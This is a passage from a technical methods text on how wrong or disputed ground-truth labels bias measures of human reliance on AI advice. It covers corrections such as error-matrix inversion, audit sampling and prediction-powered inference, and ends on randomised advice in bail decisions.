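When labels are wrong more often than the advice (e > 1 − p), label errors make up more than half of the "AI wrong" cases. The measured over-reliance rate then mostly reflects how often people follow right advice. A researcher who repeated an experiment with a better AI could see measured over-reliance rise from 35% to 54% and conclude that people had become complacent, although they had not changed.

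The distortion depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the person, which depends partly on who is in the study. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of all cases and its errors are unrelated to people's errors. Experts who are right 90% of the time disagree with it in 14% of cases, and the AI is right in 68% of those. Novices who are right 60% of the time disagree with it in 41% of cases, and the AI is right in 93% of those. If both groups switch to right advice 70% of the time and to wrong advice 20% of the time, 10% label noise raises measured over-reliance from 20% to about 30% for experts and 49% for novices, who are the participants in most reliance experiments.

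Research on image recognition confirms that label errors are especially common among an AI's apparent mistakes. Haolin Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran public classifiers on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, which labels each photograph with one of 1,000 classes, and compared the labels with a later human relabelling. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among photographs that one standard classifier, ResNet-50, appeared to get wrong, and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in the main comparison appeared to get wrong.

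This is a particular problem when researchers deliberately select cases of wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did with their hotel reviews. Suppose that 5% of labels in a two-answer task are wrong at random and that the AI's answers match the labels in 86% of cases. About a third of the AI's apparent errors are then label errors. A researcher who selects eight apparent errors should expect the AI to have been right in two or three of them, and adding eight cases of right advice to balance the set does not help.

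### Comparing accuracy between randomised groups

Random label errors do less harm to comparisons of accuracy. If A is the true accuracy of a group's final decisions, some right decisions lose credit and some wrong ones gain it:

Measured accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e = e + (1 − 2e)A

When a researcher subtracts one group's accuracy from another's, the first e cancels:

Measured difference = (1 − 2e) × true difference

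With 10% label errors, the measured difference is 80% of the true one. In the earlier example of a new interface that raised accuracy from 72% to 78%, the study would report a rise from 67.6% to 72.4%, or 4.8 percentage points instead of 6. It would need at least 50% more decisions to detect the smaller difference with the same certainty, but a benefit would not appear as a harm unless more than half of the labels were wrong. This holds only if both groups have the same label error rate. Random assignment makes that likely, but two hospitals that keep records differently may well have different error rates.

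Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, derive the equivalent formula for classifiers and extend it to any number of answers. If there are c possible answers and wrong labels are spread evenly across the incorrect ones, the factor is 1 − ce/(c − 1). With three answers and 10% label errors, a study would measure 85% of the true difference. The formula also applies to people because it depends only on how often the answers are right.

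Toner and Storkey also prove that uniform random noise is the only kind that always preserves the ranking of the options. With other kinds, the option that scores best against the labels may not be the best. In one test, they switched labels between particular pairs of classes for 42% of the data and trained simple classifiers called decision trees, in various sizes. The tree with the highest measured accuracy had a true accuracy 18% below that of the best tree. Noise that is heavier for some cases, such as difficult ones, can still preserve the ranking if it is unrelated to where the options succeed and fail. In studies of AI advice, there is often reason to doubt that this condition holds.

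### Label errors that match the AI's errors

When a case has only two possible answers, a wrong label reverses the score of every decision about it. The study then counts corrections prompted by the AI's advice as new mistakes, and vice versa. The measured effect of the advice is therefore its net benefit in correctly labelled cases minus its net benefit in wrongly labelled ones.

Suppose a trial has some doctors judge 1,000 cases alone and others judge the same cases with an AI. The AI is wrong in 160 cases, and the label contains the same error in 80 of them. Doctors working alone are right in all 160 cases but wrong in 200 others, where the AI is right. Doctors working with the AI get 60 of those 200 cases right but adopt 80 of the AI's 160 errors, 40 of them in wrongly labelled cases.

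| Type of case | Cases | Truly right, alone | Truly right, with AI | Scored right, alone | Scored right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and unaided doctors right | 640 | 640 | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| AI right, unaided doctors wrong | 200 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| AI wrong, label correct | 80 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| AI wrong, label contains the same error | 80 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 780 | 720 | 780 |

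The AI reduces the doctors' true accuracy from 80% to 78%, but the study reports a rise from 72% to 78%. Only 8% of the labels are wrong. If the same number of label errors had been random, the study would have reported a fall from about 75% to 74%, which is slightly too small but in the right direction.

Even fewer shared errors would hide the harm. If the labels contained the AI's error in 20 of the 160 cases, or 2% of all cases, the measured effect would be zero, and if they contained it in more than 20, the AI would appear to help.

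The wrong labels are hard to detect from the reliance rates. The true and measured over-reliance rates are both 50% (80/160 and 40/80), because the doctors adopt the AI's errors equally often whether or not the label is correct. The measured RAIR is 36%, compared with a true value of 30%. The AI's accuracy appears to be 92% instead of 84%, so it seems far better than doctors working alone. A hospital that read these results might encourage its doctors to follow the AI more often.

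Labels can also contain the same errors that doctors make. Suppose colleagues with the same training supplied the labels and made the same mistake in 80 of the 200 cases that unaided doctors get wrong. Suppose also that 24 of the 60 corrections fall in those 80 cases. The study would report a fall in accuracy from 88% to 81%, more than three times the true harm.

Medical statisticians have long studied this problem in diagnostic tests, where the label comes from another, imperfect test. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a new test detects 80% of infections and the reference test only 50%. If the two tests' errors are independent, scoring the new test against the reference gives the correct figure of 80%. If their results among infected patients have a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%.

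In the simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the measured difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's errors and the other test's did not. A trial of AI advice can easily meet this condition, because doctors who see the advice adopt some of the AI's errors and doctors who work alone do not. The usual statistical corrections may not fix this, since those compared in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* all performed poorly when the errors of the test and the reference were correlated.

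### How the AI and the labels come to share errors

An AI trained on one group's labels learns that group's mistakes. If the annotators tend to miss mild disease, the AI will tend to miss it too, and test labels from the same source will contain the same mistake. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, point out that a study would then count participants as right when they accepted the AI's mistake and wrong when they spotted the disease. The study would underestimate over-reliance and overestimate how useful the AI was.

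The ImageNet results suggest that such overlap can be large. ResNet-50's answer differed from the label on about a quarter of the photographs, and 28% of those had wrong labels, or about 7% of all photographs. Since 11.1% of all labels were wrong, ResNet-50 must have given the same wrong answer as the label on the remaining 4% of photographs, which is more than a third of those wrongly labelled. With 1,000 classes, this would almost never happen by chance. The overlap may come from training on labels of the same kind, or from objects that both people and classifiers easily confuse.

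Annotators may also see an AI's suggestions while labeling. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 people, who tagged quotations from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Only some of them saw a language model's suggested tags. Five people tagged each quotation, and a tag became part of the label if at least three of them chose it.

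People who saw suggestions were more confident but no faster, and they adopted the suggestions often enough to change the labels significantly. When Schroeder and colleagues scored language models against these labels, the models did significantly better than against labels from unaided annotators. The experiment shows that having people review an AI's suggestions is not enough to make the labels independent of the AI. It does not establish that the labels became less accurate, because such themes have no single correct answer.

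The AI and the annotators can also make the same errors because the same cases are hard for both. If a fracture is barely visible on an X-ray, an expert labeling it may miss it just as the AI does. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for inflammation at the roots of teeth, therefore treats a label's independence and its accuracy as separate properties. A label from a separate three-dimensional scan is independent of the original X-ray but imperfect, because such scans detect only 89% to 91% of the disease that tissue samples reveal. A label from the same X-ray is adequate for judging what the image shows, but not for judging whether the patient has the disease.

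### One experiment scored against two sets of labels

Baltay and colleagues scored the same decisions against two sets of labels. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once alone and once with an AI, at least four weeks apart. In the AI session, they answered both before and after seeing the advice. The AI was trained on a public collection of X-rays, and the researchers chose the 50 images so that the AI agreed with the collection's labels on 35 of them.

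A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing the original labels. Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4, and grade 1 means the signs are doubtful. No image had a public label of grade 1, but the panel gave 23 images that grade. Of the other 27, the panel moved five from healthy to diseased and none the other way.

Scored against the public labels, accuracy rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain. Scored against the panel's grades for the 27 clear images, it rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis. The students' answers before and after seeing the advice show that much of the difference between the two results comes from leaving out the doubtful images.

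| Images | Scored against | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Public labels | 184 | 59 | 4.9 |
| The 23 doubtful images | Public labels | 116 | 26 | 7.7 |
| The 27 clear images | Public labels | 68 | 33 | 2.5 |
| The 27 clear images | Panel | 61 | 40 | 1.5 |

The AI seemed most helpful on the images the panel could not classify, where it moved students towards the public label. Changing the labels of the 27 clear images, without changing which images counted, reduced the gain by only one percentage point. When Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 images and treated the doubtful ones as all healthy or all diseased, the difference between the two sessions was not significant in either case.

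Measured over-reliance also depended on the labels. Baltay and colleagues use the traditional definition, which ignores the student's first answer, and divide the number of over-reliant answers by all trials with the AI. On the 27 clear images, over-reliance was 11.4% with the public labels and 7.8% with the panel's labels. As a share of trials with wrong advice, it fell from about 44% to 35%. The whole change came from the five relabelled images. On three, the AI had reported disease, and 101 answers that had counted as over-reliance became correct. On the other two, it had reported a healthy knee, and 51 answers that had counted as correct became over-reliance.

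The experiment does not provide evidence that the AI and the public labels shared errors. The AI matched the public label on 61% of the images where the panel disagreed with the label, and on 82% of those where the panel agreed with it. But the researchers had fixed the number and type of AI errors in advance, so the 50 images cannot show how the AI would behave on the full collection.

The panel's labels are not necessarily closer to the truth than the public ones, either. Before the panel members discussed the images, their agreement on the five grades had a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the simpler choice between healthy and diseased, kappa was 0.38. The panel also gave higher grades on average than the public labels, perhaps because its members were more inclined to see disease. The experiment therefore shows that the results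 depend on which experts supply the labels, but it does not show which results are correct.

### How common wrong labels are

Earlier research on label noise mostly concerned the data used to train AI. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) drew attention to the labels used to test it. In that study, an algorithm flagged suspicious labels and crowd workers checked them. Error rates in later audits vary widely with the task and with what counts as an error.

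Guo reports label error rates for two image collections that researchers often use to test AI. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the label differs from the most common of about 50 human votes in 0.8% of images. For ImageNet, the error rate is 11.1% according to one relabelling and 15.7% according to another. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of photographs, so they also contain errors or differences of interpretation. The table shows how each error rate would affect the running example if the errors were random.

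| Labels | Error rate | Measured over-reliance rate (true rate 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 22% |
| ImageNet, first relabelling | 11.1% | 37% |
| ImageNet, second relabelling | 15.7% | 41% |

The error rate also depends on what the label records. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) checked collections in which annotators draw a box around each object and name it. Wrong names were rare, typically below 1%, but missing boxes were much more common. In COCO, a large collection, the audit found 16,219 missing boxes, or 2,685 under a stricter standard. These labels would therefore be fairly safe for a study in which people identify a marked object, but less safe for one in which they judge whether an object is present.

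Label errors may also be more common for one answer than the other. *RePOPE* (2025) rechecked the labels in a test that uses COCO images to check whether AI models report objects that are not there. Wrong labels were much more common where the recorded answer was "yes" than where it was "no", and correcting them changed the ranking of the models. If a reliance study used such labels, an AI that rightly answered "no" would often appear to be wrong. People would seem to over-rely on "no" more than on "yes", even if they treated both kinds of advice the same way.

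Raees and Papangelis found reliance experiments with tasks ranging from reading handwritten digits to interpreting medical images and predicting re-offending. Labels for digits are seldom in doubt, but medical labels are often an expert's opinion. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) cites disagreement between experts of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in studies of satellite images. These figures are not error rates, because when there are only two possible answers, at least one of the experts who disagree must be right, and experts who agree may have made the same mistake.

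## Estimating the label error rate and correcting for it

Label error rates differ so much between tasks that a researcher correcting a reliance study cannot safely use a rate from another study. They can estimate the rate for their own labels if experts, a better test or a later record can supply a trustworthy answer for at least some of the cases.

### Checking a random sample of labels

An audit sample is a random selection of cases whose labels experts check. The experts should not see the original label, the AI's advice or the participant's decisions. In the tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators often adopted the suggestions they saw, and an expert who sees the original label may do the same.

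For difficult cases, researchers often use adjudication, in which several experts agree on one answer. The medical images in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018) had grades from individual specialists and a single grade that a group of doctors reached through discussion. A lone adjudicator is less convincing, because when two doctors disagree and a third decides, a different third doctor might have decided the other way. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* and therefore treat the adjudicator's answer as one more opinion.

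The audit should sample items rather than decisions. In the hotel-review experiment, 199 people judged the same 16 reviews, so one wrong label would affect the scoring of 199 decisions. With so few items, researchers should check them all. The running example assumes that each of the 1,000 disagreement cases concerns a different item.

Suppose that 10% of the labels in the running example are wrong at random and that experts check 250 of the 1,000 cases. If the sample mirrors the whole study exactly, they find the following.

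| Experts' verdict and participant's choice | Cases checked | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right, person switched | 140 | 14 | 10% |
| Advice right, person kept the initial decision | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Advice wrong, person switched | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Advice wrong, person kept the initial decision | 40 | 4 | 10% |

The table gives separate error rates for right and wrong advice, and for followed and rejected advice, because label errors may cluster in one of these groups. But the estimates for small groups are very rough. One wrong label in a sample of ten is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

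### Inverting the error matrix

With 10% label errors, the study scores 508 of the 600 switches as "AI right" and 92 as "AI wrong". Let R be the number of switches to advice that was truly right and W the number to advice that was truly wrong. Each measured count mixes the two:

508 = 0.9R + 0.1W

92 = 0.1R + 0.9W

The four coefficients form the error matrix, and inverting it to solve for R and W gives the true values, R = 560 and W = 40. The study scores the other 400 cases as 232 "AI right" and 168 "AI wrong", and the same calculation corrects these counts to 240 and 160. The over-reliance rate is then 40/(40 + 160), or 20%, instead of the measured 35%.

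Right and wrong advice may have different label error rates. Let e₁ be the share of right advice that the study scores as wrong, e₀ the share of wrong advice that it scores as right, and n the number of cases in the group. Then:

R = (number scored "AI right" − e₀n) / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

For the switches, this is (508 − 60)/0.8 = 560. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It requires labels that are better than chance, meaning e₁ + e₀ is less than 1.

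The medical trial in the previous section shows why one error rate may not be enough. The AI was wrong in 160 of 1,000 cases. The labels repeated its error in 80 of those cases and were otherwise correct, so the study scored the AI as right in 920 cases. With e₁ = 0 and e₀ = 0.5, the formula gives (920 − 500)/0.5 = 840, the true number of cases the AI got right. A researcher who knew only that 8% of all labels were wrong, and used 0.08 for both e₁ and e₀, would get (920 − 80)/0.84 = 1,000 and conclude that the AI never made a mistake.

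### The price in precision

Inversion removes the bias but magnifies chance variation, because it divides by 1 − e₁ − e₀. When both error rates equal e, the divisor is 1 − 2e, which approaches zero as e approaches 50%. The next table gives 95% margins of error for the running example, assuming the researcher knows e exactly and all decisions are independent.

| Label error rate | Margin for final accuracy (72%) | Margin for the over-reliance rate (20%) |
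|---|---|---|
| 0% | ±3 points | ±6 points |
| 10% | ±4 points | ±9 points |
| 20% | ±5 points | ±14 points |
| 30% | ±8 points | ±23 points |
| 40% | ±15 points | ±48 points |

When the label error rate is 40%, the corrected over-reliance rate is almost uninformative, even with 1,000 cases. No correction is possible at 50%, because the labels are no better than random.

In practice, the researcher has only an estimate of e, and a small mistake in it can change the over-reliance rate considerably. The following results come from the same data, in which the true error rate is 10%.

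| Assumed label error rate | Over-reliance rate | RAIR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 35% | 69% | 68% |
| 5% | 30% | 69% | 70% |
| 8% | 24% | 70% | 71% |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 72% |
| 12% | 14% | 70% | 73% |
| 15% | 2% | 71% | 75% |

RAIR hardly changes, but the over-reliance rate can take almost any value below 35%. If the assumed label error rate is higher than 15.3%, the formula gives a negative number of switches to wrong advice. This is impossible, so either the assumed rate is too high or the errors are not random.

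An audit of 250 cases that finds 25 wrong labels puts the error rate between about 6% and 14%. As the error rate rises across that range, the corrected over-reliance rate falls from 28% to 8%, before allowing for chance variation in people's decisions. Comparisons of accuracy are much less sensitive to the error rate. In the earlier example of an interface that seemed to raise accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, the same range gives a corrected gain of 5.5 to 6.6 points.

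A researcher can use simulation to combine the uncertainty from sampling with the uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a language model that judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. Judged against experts' answers for 164 pairs, the model was right about 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The analysis then repeated these steps 10,000 times: it drew 82 papers at random with replacement, calculated the share of similar pairs, drew new error rates from the range consistent with the 164 pairs, and used them to correct the share with the Rogan–Gladen formula. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. In a reliance study, the researcher would draw participants instead of papers and keep each person's decisions together, because some people switch more readily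 than others.

### Rechecking only the cases that look like mistakes

Asking experts to recheck only cases in which the participant's final decision contradicts the label saves effort, but it misses wrong labels that agree with the decision. In the running example, the experts recheck 324 cases: 92 switches scored "AI wrong" and 232 kept decisions scored "AI right". They find 72 wrong labels, and every correction turns an apparent mistake into a correct decision. Another 28 wrong labels go unchecked because they agree with the participant's final decision.

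| | Truth | Original labels | After one-sided rechecking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 67.6% | 74.8% |
| Over-reliance rate | 20% | 35% | 16% |
| RAIR | 70% | 69% | 72% |

All three results now look better than the truth. If A is the true accuracy, one-sided rechecking gives a measured accuracy of A + (1 − A)e, so even someone who guessed at random between two answers would appear to be right 55% of the time. The bias is worse if researchers recheck only one group. Suppose people with and without the AI are equally accurate, at 72%, and experts review only the apparent mistakes of those who had it. The study would then report accuracies of 74.8% with the AI and 67.6% without it, a false benefit of about seven points.

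Medical researchers know this procedure as discrepant analysis. Green, Black and Johnson explain that when a new test detects infections that the reference test misses, the study wrongly counts them as false positives. To correct this, laboratories ran another test on these specimens, reclassified those it confirmed as infected, and recalculated the new test's performance. They did not run the extra test on specimens where the new test and the reference agreed. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* shows that this usually makes the new test look better than it is. Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, rejects the procedure altogether.

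Some laboratories still use a form of it. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compares two tests for respiratory viruses. Researchers retested the specimens on which the two disagreed with a third test and took the majority result as the new reference. When the first two tests agreed, they already formed a majority, so this method could not detect an error they shared. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* describes a safer practice, in which researchers investigated the discrepancies and reported what they found, but calculated the test's performance from the original results.

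Rechecking every case scored "AI wrong", whatever the participant decided, causes fewer problems. In the running example, experts would check 260 cases and find that the advice was right in 80 of them. Participants switched in 36 of the remaining 180, which gives the correct over-reliance rate of 20%. The AI's estimated accuracy would still be too high, at 82% instead of 80%, because 20 of its errors would still be scored "AI right". The over-reliance estimate is correct only if participants switch as often on these missed errors as on the others. If the labels tend to miss the errors most likely to fool participants, the estimate will be too low.

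### Combining many cheap labels with a few checked ones

Researchers can also correct the average without inverting a matrix. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method for studies that have many predictions from an AI model and a small number of trustworthy measurements. It works equally well when the cheap answers are a reliance study's original labels. In the formula below, f is the cheap answer and Y the expert's answer, each written as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

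Estimate = average of f in unaudited cases − average of (f − Y) in audited cases

The second term, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, is the average amount by which the proxy labels are too high. Survey statisticians have long known the formula as the difference estimator. If the audit is a random sample, the estimate is right on average, however poor the proxy labels are.

The over-reliance rate is the share of cases with a switch to wrong advice divided by the share with wrong advice, and the researcher estimates the two shares separately. In the running example, the advice is wrong in 26% of the 750 unaudited cases according to the labels. In the 250 audited cases, it is wrong in 26% according to the labels but 20% according to the experts. Subtracting this difference from the unaudited figure gives a corrected share of 26 − (26 − 20) = 20% of all cases. For switches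 to wrong advice, the share is 9.2% in both sets of cases according to the labels and 4% in the audited cases according to the experts, so the corrected share is 9.2 − (9.2 − 4) = 4%. Dividing 4% by 20% gives an over-reliance rate of 20%.

The experts' answers alone would have given the same result, because this audit matches the study exactly. The cheap labels help when the audit doesn't match. If the audit happened to include too many AI errors, the cheap labels would show a higher rate of errors in the audit than in the other 750 cases, and the formula would adjust the estimate downwards.

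Very noisy labels can do more harm than good, since they add their own chance variation. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore introduced a weight, λ, for the cheap answers:

Estimate = average of Y in audited cases + λ × (average of f in unaudited cases − average of f in audited cases)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the cheap answers. The researcher calculates from the data which λ gives the narrowest interval. The next table compares the methods in the running example, using approximations that are most accurate in large samples.

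| Method, with 250 audited and 750 unaudited cases | 95% margin for the over-reliance rate |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers in the audited cases only | ±11 points |
| Inversion, with error rates estimated separately for followed and rejected advice | ±18 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±15 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ (0.34) | ±9 points |

Inversion and the original form of prediction-powered inference both do worse here than discarding the 750 error-prone labels. Almost a third of the "AI wrong" labels are errors, so the labels carry only modest information about over-reliance. With the best λ, using them improves the estimate about as much as checking another 110 cases would.

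*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for averages of yes-or-no answers in large samples, inversion is always less precise than the original prediction-powered method unless the language model's labels are perfect. The weighted version is as precise as any standard method can be. The paper also tests the methods on people's choices between answers from two chatbots, where language models supplied the labels and a random 10% of the human choices served as the audit. The 90% intervals for one chatbot's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the weighted method and 76 to 96 points wide with inversion. In several comparisons, intervals that treated the language models' labels as true never contained the correct win rate.

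A simple calculation gives almost the same precision as the best λ. The experts find that the AI was wrong in 9 of the 23 audited switches scored "AI wrong" and in 1 of the 127 scored "AI right". Applying these shares to all 92 switches scored "AI wrong" and all 508 scored "AI right" gives 36 + 4 = 40 switches to wrong advice. For kept decisions, the experts find wrong advice in 36 of the 42 audited cases scored "AI wrong" and 4 of the 58 scored "AI right", which gives 144 + 16 = 160 in the whole study. The over-reliance rate is again 40/(40 + 160) = 40/200.

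These shares apply only to the study the audit came from. If half of the advice had been wrong instead of a fifth, only 10% of the cases scored "AI wrong" would have been label errors instead of 31%, even though the labels were no more accurate. Inversion uses the label error rate, which is 10% in both situations, so it is the better choice when a researcher has to take error rates from another set of cases with labels from the same source. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirms this in a test with language models as judges. When the audit contained a different mix of right and wrong answers from the main data, inversion stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the truth on average, while a method based on shares like those above was off by up to 14 points.

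Prediction-powered inference can go wrong in two ways. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that confidence intervals come out too narrow if researchers train the model that predicts the labels on the same cases they use for the audit. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers a version for researchers who have to use their few trustworthy labels for both purposes. Song and colleagues also find that every method is biased when the chance of having a trustworthy label depends on the unknown answer itself, as it would in an audit that included only patients who later had surgery.

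### Cases on which experts disagree

An audit assumes that experts can establish the right answer. Sometimes they disagree about a fact, such as whether a faint line on an X-ray is a fracture. In other cases, more than one answer is defensible because the question can be interpreted in different ways. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy.

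Suppose that in 100 of the 200 cases with wrong advice in the running example, three of five experts reject the advice and two support it. People switch in 30 of these disputed cases and in 10 of the 100 undisputed ones. The researcher can treat the disputed cases in several ways.

| Treatment of the 100 disputed cases | Over-reliance rate | RAIR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote: the advice is wrong | 20% | 70% | 72% |
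| Soft labels: the advice is 60% wrong and 40% right | 17.5% | 68% | 70% |
| Exclusion | 10% | 70% | 72% |
| Either answer counts as correct | 10% | 70% | 75% |

A majority vote of five experts gives a case the same label whether they split 3–2 or all agree. Elangovan and colleagues show how this affects scores, using chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists. Three other radiologists matched the majority in about 95% of cases where the five were nearly unanimous, but in only 63% where they split 3–2, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Disputed cases therefore reveal little about who judges well, and on these cases a participant with an expert's skill would often be scored as having followed wrong advice or rejected right advice.

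**Soft labels** preserve the experts' disagreement by giving each answer partial credit. If 60% of experts judge the AI's advice wrong, a switch to that advice counts as 0.6 of a switch to wrong advice and 0.4 of a switch to right advice. No participant can then score 100%, because even the better answer earns only 0.6. Soft labels make sense if the experts' votes are a fair guide to the probability that each answer is true, but experts may differ in skill or share the same mistake. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates each annotator's pattern of errors and uses it to calculate the credit. In tests on simulated and real data, rankings of AI systems were more stable with this method than with majority vote. The method is a latent-class model, a type of model researchers can also use when they have no trustworthy labels.

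Averaging experts' ratings is harder to defend when the experts apply different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated an AI system's responses about mental health on a five-point scale. One expert gave 170 responses a 4 for how well they set boundaries, and another gave 163 of those responses a 2, so the average of 3 matches neither expert's judgement.

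Exclusion halves the over-reliance rate in the example without any change in behavior, because it removes the cases in which people most often followed the rejected advice. It can also change comparisons between people and AI. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) compared an AI system with dermatologists on skin conditions, counting an answer as correct if the right condition was among the top three. In one of its two datasets, the dermatologists scored 92% and the AI 82% on cases where all three members of a panel agreed, but both scored 75% where only two agreed. A study that kept only the unanimous cases would find a clear human advantage that is absent from most of the data.

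**Counting either answer as correct** suits cases in which both are defensible. These cases then drop out of both reliance rates, since nobody can over-rely or under-rely when every choice is acceptable. Researchers have to ask the experts to identify these cases. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues contrast the usual instruction to choose one answer with an instruction to mark every reasonable answer. When experts must choose one, a split vote may mean that they disagree, that some were careless, or that all of them found both answers acceptable.

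The difference affected results when Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues compared ways of choosing a language model to replace human raters, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The usual method sometimes selected a model that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected with ratings that allowed several answers. In simulations for an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, yes-or-no classifications based on a single rating per item differed from those of the full population of raters for 30% of items. The research concerned ratings of text for qualities such as toxicity, so the size of the effect in reliance studies is unknown. An audit can still easily include the option "both answers are defensible".

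Researchers should choose a treatment before they see the participants' decisions, since the choice can move the over-reliance rate from 20% to 10%, as in the table. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of expert agreement. In the example, the rates would be 10% for undisputed wrong advice and 30% for disputed wrong advice, which is more informative than any of the four combined figures.

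### Choosing the size of the audit

The over-reliance rate depends only on cases with wrong advice, so the audit has to contain enough of them. Let o be the expected over-reliance rate, p the share of disagreement cases in which the advice is right, and d the margin of error the researcher will accept. Using only the experts' answers, the number of cases to check is:

m = 3.84 × o(1 − o) / [d² × (1 − p)]

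For an over-reliance rate of 20% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives the following numbers.

| Advice right in disagreement cases | Cases to check |
|---|---|
| 50% | 123 |
| 80% | 307 |
| 95% | 1,229 |

The audit must therefore be much larger when the AI is accurate. A researcher who has no estimate of the over-reliance rate can set o to 50%, the value that requires the largest audit, which raises the middle figure to 480. A better approach is to check 50 to 100 random cases first, estimate o and p from them, and then calculate how many more to check.

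Also using the unaudited labels, with the best λ, reduces the middle figure from 307 to about 210. Checking a larger share of the cases scored "AI wrong" than of those scored "AI right" can reduce it further. Unlike one-sided rechecking, this audit samples both groups and weights the results. If experts check half of the "AI wrong" cases and a quarter of the others, each checked case counts as two in the first group and four in the second. For researchers who use inversion, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a procedure for choosing the make-up of the audit sample to shorten the confidence interval.

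Labels can contain errors even when an audit finds none. If experts check 60 labels and all are correct, the error rate could still be as high as 5%, which would raise the measured over-reliance rate in the running example from 20% to 29%.

The formula may also give a number of cases larger than the study contains. In the running example, a margin of five points requires 1,229 cases, but the study has only 1,000. Even if experts checked every label, the margin would be 5.5 points, so the researcher would have to recruit more participants or collect more items.

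## Missing outcomes in studies that randomise AI advice

An audit can correct wrong labels, but when a judge sets bail instead of releasing a defendant, no expert can find out how the defendant would have behaved after release. The cases with missing outcomes are also not a random sample, because judges tend to set bail for the people they consider most likely to cause trouble.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that researchers can still learn whether AI advice reduces a judge's errors by showing the advice in a random half of cases. They applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing soon after an arrest, the judge either releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail, which the person must deposit before leaving jail. Below, "release" means release on a signature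 bond, and "misconduct" means the later event that the study tracks, such as a new crime.

### Randomising the advice but not the decision

The software calculates a recommendation for every case, but the judge sees it only in a randomly selected half. The judge still makes every decision, so researchers can run such a trial even where the law does not let an algorithm decide. The cases without advice show how the judge decides alone on average. They do not show how the judge would have decided a particular advised case alone, because the judge does not record an initial decision before seeing the advice, as participants in a two-stage experiment do.

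Ben-Michael and colleagues score each decision against one potential outcome, which is how the person would behave if the judge released them. Release is correct for someone who would commit no misconduct, and bail is correct for someone who would. The judge can therefore make two kinds of error:

- A **false negative** occurs when the judge releases someone who then commits misconduct.
- A **false positive** occurs when the judge sets bail for someone who would have committed no misconduct after release.

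The records show every false negative and every true negative (a release with no misconduct afterwards). They never show a false positive, because the judge did not release the person.

Randomisation makes the two groups of cases alike on average, so the same share of people in each would commit misconduct if released. The advice must also affect people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. If the judge told a defendant about a high risk score and this deterred the defendant from misconduct, the advice would have changed the outcome without changing the decision. Finally, the advice in one case must not affect the decision in another. Such an effect, which statisticians call spillover, would occur if a judge learned from the recommendations and applied the lessons to cases where they saw none.

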